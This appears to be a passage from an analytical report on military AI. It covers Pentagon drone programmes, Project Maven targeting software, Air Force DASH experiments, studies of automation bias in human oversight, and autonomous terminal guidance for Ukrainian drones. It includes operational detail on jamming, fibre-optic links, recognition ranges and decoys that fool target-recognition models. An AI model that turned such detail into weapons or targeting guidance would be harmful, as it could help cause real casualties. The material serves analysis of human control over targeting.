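The boats' problems suggest that the Pentagon was wrong to treat the number of machines as the main measure of progress. Each of two boats may work well with its own maker's software but fail when a third company's program has to control both. The Pentagon did not name the companies that would develop shared control software for Replicator until November 2024, which left less than a year before the deadline to connect the products, test them together and train crews.

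Deliveries have grown since then, though not all count towards the original goal. Executive Gov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a new Pentagon office supplied forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 robotic vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026. The office's work is meant to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026) describes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

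A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones through competitions. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reported in June that ten companies had orders for 20,000 drones but had shipped about 2,960, 2,400 of them made by one company. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, says 30,000 were bought, which was the original target. After a second competition, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

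The winner of the first competition, a Ukrainian design, used optical fibre rather than autonomy to overcome jamming. The drone trails up to 20 kilometres of fibre, which carries video to the operator and commands back. The operator keeps control where a radio link would fail, but must give each drone full attention until it hits its target. Buying thousands of these drones therefore does not bring the Pentagon closer to having one soldier direct many machines.

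## Software that speeds up targeting, 2017–2026

Before a drone or an artillery battery can attack, somebody has to find the target, check what it is and approve the attack. Most of this is desk work, and in 2017 the Pentagon began to automate parts of it with software for spotting vehicles and people in drone video. A system developed from this software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

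### Project Maven and the protest at Google

Robert Work established Project Maven in the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) and gave it a narrow first task, helping analysts who watched drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. Drones recorded far more video than the analysts could watch, and some filmed round the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

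The software used object detection. People draw boxes around vehicles and other objects in thousands of images and label each box. A neural network then adjusts its internal settings until its boxes and labels closely match theirs. On new video, the network produces boxes with labels and confidence scores. Users set the minimum score for a box to appear on the screen. A lower minimum catches more real vehicles but also marks more rocks and shadows as vehicles. The Department of Defense said in 2017 that Maven would start with 38 classes of objects. By that December, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand.

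*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the project's poor start. Special forces in Somalia received the software at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

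Google was among the companies that supplied algorithms. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against the work and a dozen resigned, according to Best Practice AI. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. The project continued after the protest, and the military kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the work.

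A Google engineer complained to Manson that people always said the technology would save lives but never explained how. Kraus answers that software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

Early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch video. From 2018 the project's head, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had several organisations build a dedicated platform. The version by Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose troops deploy at short notice, began testing it for targeting. In 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, including 267 on the busiest day.

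### How a target moves through the system

Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood. A detection algorithm draws a yellow box around the launcher in the image, and an analyst confirms or rejects the identification.

The system then shows the location on a map alongside information such as drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024. Before this, CSIS reports, analysts sometimes had to combine printouts from separate terminals, and Cukor estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. An intercepted order to the launcher's crew is strong confirmation, but a second photograph labelled by the same algorithm may only repeat the mistake made in the first, as the second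 Patriot battery did in 2003.

If the analyst nominates the launcher as a target, the software passes the request to the people who must act on it. Staff officers fix its exact position, rank it against other targets, and check for nearby civilians and places on the no-strike list. A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be legal, and a commander approves or refuses it. Probasco (2024) stresses in *Building the Tech Coalition* that these decisions still follow established Army procedures. The software mainly replaces the manual work of collecting data, forwarding requests and matching weapons to targets.

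An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missile units by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user selects one and can order the strike from the same screen. Analysts later record the damage in the same system.

The ranking corresponds to level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the software suggests an option that nobody has to follow. The software has more influence at the start of the process, where it determines which images an analyst is likely to look at. If the algorithm misses a second launcher in the same wood, the commander may never get to consider it.

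Large language models have since been added to the system. Analysts can ask questions in ordinary English, and the models look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that the models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The model in use has been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company is challenging in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their technology for classified networks. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

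### What the speed claims measured

The Army tested a similar chain in the Arizona desert in September 2020, at a demonstration called Project Convergence. The U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (2020) describes a program named Firestorm that delivered reconnaissance data, recommended the best weapon and assigned the task to the unit that had it. Officials claimed to have cut the process from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes but only about 220 metres in 20 seconds, so the time saved could determine whether it escapes.

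Army officials did not always time the same steps. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), the 20 seconds ran from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage, and depended on the quality of the network. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, the general in charge of Army Futures Command claimed a similar time for earlier experiments, but counted up to when the artillery opened fire. Neither figure includes the shell's flight. Twenty seconds is very little time to check for civilians or get legal advice, so it is plausible mainly for types of target that a commander has already approved. Roque, who watched the demonstration, reported in *Lessons learned* (2020) that there were multiple misfires.

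The 18th Airborne Corps practised with the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. In 2024 the corps said it could complete a "digital target pass" in under a minute, C4ISRNET reported. In this process, software processes the data, identifies possible targets and sends them to a firing unit, according to a corps general quoted by MeriTalk (2024).

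Probasco, whose team interviewed the system's users and developers, reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues cite her brief for a hundredfold reduction in targeting time, but the hundredfold reduction she reports is in staff, not time. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. Even if the true saving is much smaller, it matters to a headquarters that has to move quickly or hide, because a smaller staff needs fewer vehicles, radios and tents.

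Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. One commander making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the cell's 20 members divided the decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force compared people and software more directly in three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spent up to two weeks building tools for one step in managing a battle, and military crews worked on simulated problems with and without the tools. Canadians took part in the first and third experiments, and Britons in the third.

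Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing, whose training squadron hosted the experiments, wrote the Air Force's accounts of them. The results in the table come from Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

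| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a course of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Crews with software decided seven times as fast | Software answered in under 10 seconds | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes |
| Output | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Not reported |
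| Quality | Software made about as many errors as people | Software was about as accurate as people | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of the human plans |

In DASH 1 the crews first worked without software and then used it on similar but not identical problems, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

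DASH 2 illustrates a drawback of having many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If software makes errors at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 options would be unusable. An officer would need 50 minutes to read all 300 at ten seconds each. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes.

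The errors were also hard to notice. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The weapon suited the target, so an officer would spot the mistake only by also considering the weather. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to account for such factors.

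DASH 3 produced the most impressive result, but it did not test whether developers had fixed that problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields. The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes human performance in general. Selecting the best tool after a test tends to exaggerate its quality, because luck may have contributed to its score.

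Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The winning company had reformatted all the data for its program beforehand. None of the tools was ready for use, and drafting courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out.

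Small errors add up over many steps. If each of the 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and never corrected, only 67 per cent of the finished plans would be error-free. In May 2026 the Air Force began to test such chains by linking tools for three steps. An officer said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no error rate.

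The published DASH 3 scores compare people with software but do not measure the plans that people chose or corrected with the software's help. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" and said this increased her trust in the system. If she found and added the missing 20 per cent, the team may have done better than either score suggests. To find out, the Air Force would have to grade the plans her crew finally approved.

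### Accuracy against human analysts

Few figures on the accuracy of Maven's image recognition are public. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which the system correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Bloomberg published the figures in 2024 and reported that the rate could fall below 30 per cent in snow. The software has changed since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026.

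Soldiers can sometimes detect such a drop themselves. According to Probasco, soldiers in the corps's exercises noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. But unlike the organisers of an exercise, who know where the targets are, nobody in a war has a complete list of enemy launchers to compare with the boxes on the screen.

Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still find more targets, because it can examine every image. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. If an area contained 100 launchers and analysts had time for a tenth of the images, they would find about eight launchers at 84 per cent accuracy, while software with 60 per cent accuracy would find 60. But if half of the software's boxes were wrong, as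 in Maven's early days, people would have to check 120 boxes to find those 60. In snow, at 30 per cent accuracy, the software would miss 70 launchers, so a failure to detect any in a forest would not be good evidence that none were there.

### When review becomes the slowest step

Suppose people spend 10 minutes of a 60-minute targeting cycle judging whether to attack, and software cuts the other 50 minutes to one.

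| | Other work | Human judgment | Total | Judgment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 17% |
| With the software | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 91% |
| Software made twice as fast again | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 95% |
| Judgment cut by half instead | 1 min | 5 min | 6 min | 83% |

Doubling the software's speed again saves 30 seconds, but halving the time for judgment saves five minutes. A commander who wants more speed will therefore try to shorten the reviewer's time. Even software that worked instantly could make the whole cycle only six times as fast. The officer who reported doing five or six tasks in place of one described a gain of about that size.

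A larger number of targets also leaves less time to review each one. If the software delivers one target a minute and each takes ten minutes to judge, a headquarters needs ten reviewers to keep up. With only one reviewer, it must let targets wait, discard most of them or approve each in a minute. Manson says in GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson says the steps before it now happen so fast that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe to her how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions.

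CSIS is more favourable, arguing that the system can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. That is possible if a headquarters uses some of the saved time for checking. With 30 minutes for judgment instead of ten, the cycle in the example would take 31 minutes, about half as long as before. But each reviewer would review only two targets an hour, so the Army would need 500 reviewers to meet its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

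## Experiments on how people rely on machine advice

An officer who accepts every recommendation from a targeting program may be relying on it too much, or the program may be right every time. Experimenters can tell which because they set the task and know the right answers. In the usual design, a person identifies a target, receives advice and then keeps or changes their first answer.

### What a changed answer means

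The informative cases are those in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer:

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Sign of automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Sign of algorithm aversion | Correct use |

Following good advice sometimes means replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so a single mistake of this kind does not show that someone is biased. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right with probability *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, the machine is right in 79 per cent of their disagreements, so the person should normally switch. If the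 machine is right only half the time, it is right in 30 per cent of them, and the person should normally keep their own answer. Someone who has time to look again can do better than by always switching or never switching.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied research on automation bias to missile control in 2004. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can change targets in flight, so an operator may have to choose quickly which missile to divert to an urgent target. The choice depends on each missile's position and fuel, and the importance of the target it would abandon. Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Much of the early research on automation bias, however, concerned pilots or other narrow groups.

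### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much broader sample of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

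In most rounds, respondents then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time under both descriptions.

Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. Harder images made them 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice, and describing the AI as well tested rather than still in testing added 1.7 points. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round right. The best performers also paid more attention to the description, switching 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent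 for one still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected experience of AI to have a curved effect. People who know nothing about AI might distrust it, people who know a little might overestimate both their knowledge and the technology, and people who know a lot might recognise its limits. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners become overconfident after learning a little about a subject. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and practical experience, then combined the three in an index. Their statistical model gave these chances of switching after AI advice:

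| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The researchers concluded that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, that people with a little were prone to automation bias, and that reliance levelled off among those with the most. The rise in reliance between the first two groups is reasonably clear, but the figures combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so a person who changes their answer 25 per cent of the time may be following bad advice or correcting their own mistakes.

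The fall at the upper end is less certain. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at a combined score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was about 0.9, where the model predicts about 19 per cent, almost the same as for complete beginners. Data for the knowledge measure are also limited at the upper end, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

Better evidence that a background in AI helps comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little background, only about half of their changes were improvements. That share rose to nearly 70 per cent as background increased, which suggests that people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad. But the factors in the model of AI advice together explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in whether people switched answers, so a person's background is a poor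 guide to what they will do in any one round.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

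| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times those of the public, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The cadets probably did better, but by how much is uncertain.

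The aversion figures are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have counted all the AI advice in the easier rounds. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of all rounds included AI advice, which gives about 1,580 rounds, almost exactly the 1,592 in the results. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds.

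If the total includes rounds in which the adviser and the respondent agreed, a respondent who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as averse. The results would then not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias. The comparison of automation bias is more reliable. Cadets were more often right in practice, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to show the bias, yet they showed it less.

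Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), whether it was an AI or a human. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as matching trust to evidence of reliability. That would be sensible in a real headquarters if the evidence were accurate. In the experiment, however, both advisers were equally accurate, and participants received no feedback that might have revealed this.

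The study cannot establish that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and only 45 per cent of the 529 invited cadets chose to complete the survey, for a very small amount of course credit. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but willingness to follow an AI might. The cadets also worked without fatigue, danger or consequences for a wrong answer. They had a few seconds to identify each aircraft, but time limits are a small part of the pressure in a command post under attack.

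### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals, about their trust in AI (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer rated a series of imaginary AI systems used in a large war. He varied nine features at random, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the rules governing its use.

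On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers' trust averaged 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with the highest precision. That difference is less than half a step on the original five-point scale. Officers trusted systems more for gathering intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, and they preferred some human control and international regulation. In an earlier summary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members questioned the merits of human-machine teaming. The averages for precision suggest less skepticism, since even the lowest was above the neutral point of 0.5.

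Lushenko also studied American cadets' attitudes to AI with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. According to Kahn and colleagues, the cadets trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Neither survey gave respondents advice that might be wrong. An officer who prefers precise systems may still fail to notice when a supposedly precise one has made a mistake.

### Strikes and shooting decisions

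Two experiments tested situations closer to a decision to use force, and neither found automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from the software than from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

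This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer information from a machine to information from a person, but weaker evidence that they trust machines too little. For example, participants might approve 70 per cent of strikes based on an officer's information and 60 per cent of those based on the software's, when only 40 per cent were justified. They would then appear averse to the software while still approving far too many of its targets. Shereshevsky also warns that a single study has clear limits.

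In the other experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers in 2024 to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each officer watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot an approaching stranger by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and these labels could be right or wrong.

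The labels made no statistically significant difference, but what the stranger held did. If the published coefficients are read as an ordinary logit model (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes), they imply that in the clearer version of one scene, trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger held a camera. In the camera case, most would have shot someone who posed no threat, an error that good advice could have helped prevent.

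Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from correct labels. Even a rise from 29 to 38 per cent in the share of right decisions about the camera might not have been statistically significant.

### Why people check a reliable machine less

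In these aircraft experiments the advice was right only about half the time, far less often than an armed force would accept from a fielded system. But people can rely too much on a more accurate system. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

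In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people in a flight simulation had several tasks, one of which was to watch for engine faults that an automated monitor had missed. They caught 82 per cent of these faults when the monitor alternated between high and low reliability, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. Those who had seen the monitor perform badly had a reason to keep checking, while the others gradually stopped looking.

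It does not follow that an army should buy less accurate software. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases and people catch a share *c* of its errors, then *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases end in an error that nobody notices:

| Machine's errors | Errors people catch | Unnoticed errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |
| 1% | 60% | 4 |

In this example the more accurate machine leaves far fewer unnoticed errors, even though its users have become careless. But the users now catch only two errors per 1,000 cases, so a commander who relies on their checks as a safeguard overestimates the protection they give. The danger grows if the machine's accuracy drops suddenly, as Maven's did in snow. If its error rate rose to 20 per cent before its users noticed, and they still caught only a fifth of the errors, they would miss 160 errors per 1,000 cases.

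### Training, displays and explanations

In an earlier paper, Kahn and colleagues argued from case studies of cars, airliners and air defence that training, design and organisational processes can reduce automation bias. Kahn adds that armed forces are well placed to try these measures, because they control their users' training, procedures and equipment more closely than a company controls its customers. That control can also do harm, as it did when Patriot crews learned to trust their system.

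The cadet study's results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the study did not test for one. An academy could do that by randomly assigning some cadets to a course on the weaknesses of recognition software, then giving all the cadets the same unfamiliar task. The test would need to include good advice as well as bad, because a course that taught cadets to reject everything would eliminate automation bias but make the software useless. The warning given to the Australian trainees may have had a similar effect, although Dobos and colleagues had no unwarned group for comparison.

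Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective display designs encourage users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. An intelligence program could, for instance, ask an analyst to identify a vehicle before it reveals its own label, though this would take longer because the analyst would have to examine every image that the software could have sorted alone. Respondents in the aircraft experiments also gave an answer before they received any advice, so the results may underestimate automation bias in systems such as Maven, which put a box around a vehicle before the analyst has formed an opinion.

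Explanations have mixed effects. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced participants' aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers. Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

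The difference may depend on what an explanation lets the user check. An explanation such as "Vehicle matches launcher profile" mostly repeats the conclusion, while a photograph of the launch tubes, with the time and place, gives an officer something to compare with other reports. To measure the benefit, experimenters would have to attach explanations to both sound and unsound recommendations. If approvals of both rose equally, the explanations would have made the software more persuasive without helping users catch its mistakes.

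Language models make this test more urgent because they can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The advisers in the aircraft experiments gave only an identification, and the Australian labels were a few words long, so the results provide little evidence of how people respond to such explanations.

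## Autonomy in the war in Ukraine

People in the advice experiments could always reject the machine's answer, but drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones before an attack is over, because both armies jam radio signals along the front. A drone that has lost contact must finish the attack by itself or fail, and this problem has pushed Ukraine and Russia towards autonomy more than any doctrine has.

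### Nine seconds without a pilot

The most common Ukrainian-built drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its live camera feed. A jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes nine seconds to cover the last 250 metres, which is when the pilot most needs to correct its aim.

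Drones also lose their links because hills and buildings block the signal and because Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

Both armies have tried to keep pilots connected to their drones. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and in 2025 it began using drones that relay one another's signals. Satellite links are another option, but they depend on their operator. SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. In November, speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's service for military users, affected Ukrainian crews. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after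 three days every mission that used the service had failed.

Software on board the drone needs no radio link to the pilot. It also protects the pilot, who can launch from farther away and no longer sends radio signals that reveal their position.

### What the software does and what the pilot does

Navigation software compares the ground below with stored images, so a drone can find its way without satellites. Recognition software marks possible vehicles and people in the camera image. CSIS reports that the range of recognition software grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

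The camera limits that range. Suppose a cheap camera records an image 640 pixels wide and covers a width equal to twice its distance from the scene. A six-metre vehicle then spans about two pixels at one kilometre and 19 at 100 metres. A narrower lens or a better sensor would help, but good optics are expensive for a single-use machine.

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call "last-mile navigation", steers a drone's final approach to a target that the operator has confirmed. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a current version that draws a rectangle around each possible target. After the pilot confirms an attack, the drone homes in even if it loses contact. This puts the module at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. However, the pilot cannot call off the attack after the link is lost, even if a civilian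 car drives up beside the target.

Coordination within groups of drones had advanced much less. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments and no swarm whose drones could communicate, decide and adapt together.

Target recognition also remains unreliable. In spring 2026 an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them to make them look less like the images in a drone's memory. The founder of a German company said its model identified Russian targets with "over 80% certainty". That figure is the model's own confidence score, which can also be high for a decoy.

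Guidance also reduces the training a pilot needs. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice. This matters to an army short of people. But a pilot with one day's training may be unable to take over when the software loses the target, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

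The best-known figures come from CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The 2026 claims come from a manufacturer and the defence ministry, both quoted in Hindustan Times.

| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–15% for most pilots, 30–50% for highly skilled ones | 70–80% | Dozens of interviews, not a controlled trial |
| The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, 2026 | Not given | Two to five times the unguided rate | Manufacturer's claim |
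| Ukrainian defence ministry, September 2026 | Not given | Ten times as many successful strikes as at the start of the year | Official claim about the number of hits |

If each drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. That means eight drones at 12.5 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent, which fits CSIS's statement that one or two guided drones can replace eight or nine unguided ones. A skilled pilot who hits 40 per cent of the time needs only 2.5 drones per hit, so the guidance software saves that pilot far fewer drones.

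The improvement is less certain because some of the successes may be near misses. CSIS notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces accept a strike within a "reasonable radius". The rates are also comparable only if they count the same flights. If 40 of every 100 drones crash or lose their way before the pilot sees a target, and guidance brings 75 per cent of the other 60 to their targets, the success rate is 75 per cent for those 60 but 45 per cent for all drones launched.

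The ministry's tenfold increase cannot be used to work out a hit rate, because ten times as many guided drones with unchanged accuracy would produce the same result. The ministry also tested guidance modules that month. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

The Fourth Law says its module adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that she thought the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. If half the drones became three to four times as likely to hit and the total number stayed the same, Ukraine would get 2 to 2.5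 times as many hits.

### Delta and the shared map

Delta is the Ukrainian defence ministry's system for sharing a picture of the battlefield. When a drone crew finds a Russian gun and enters its position in Delta, other units can see the gun on their screens and attack it. The military increasingly requires makers of drones and sensors to connect their products to such systems.

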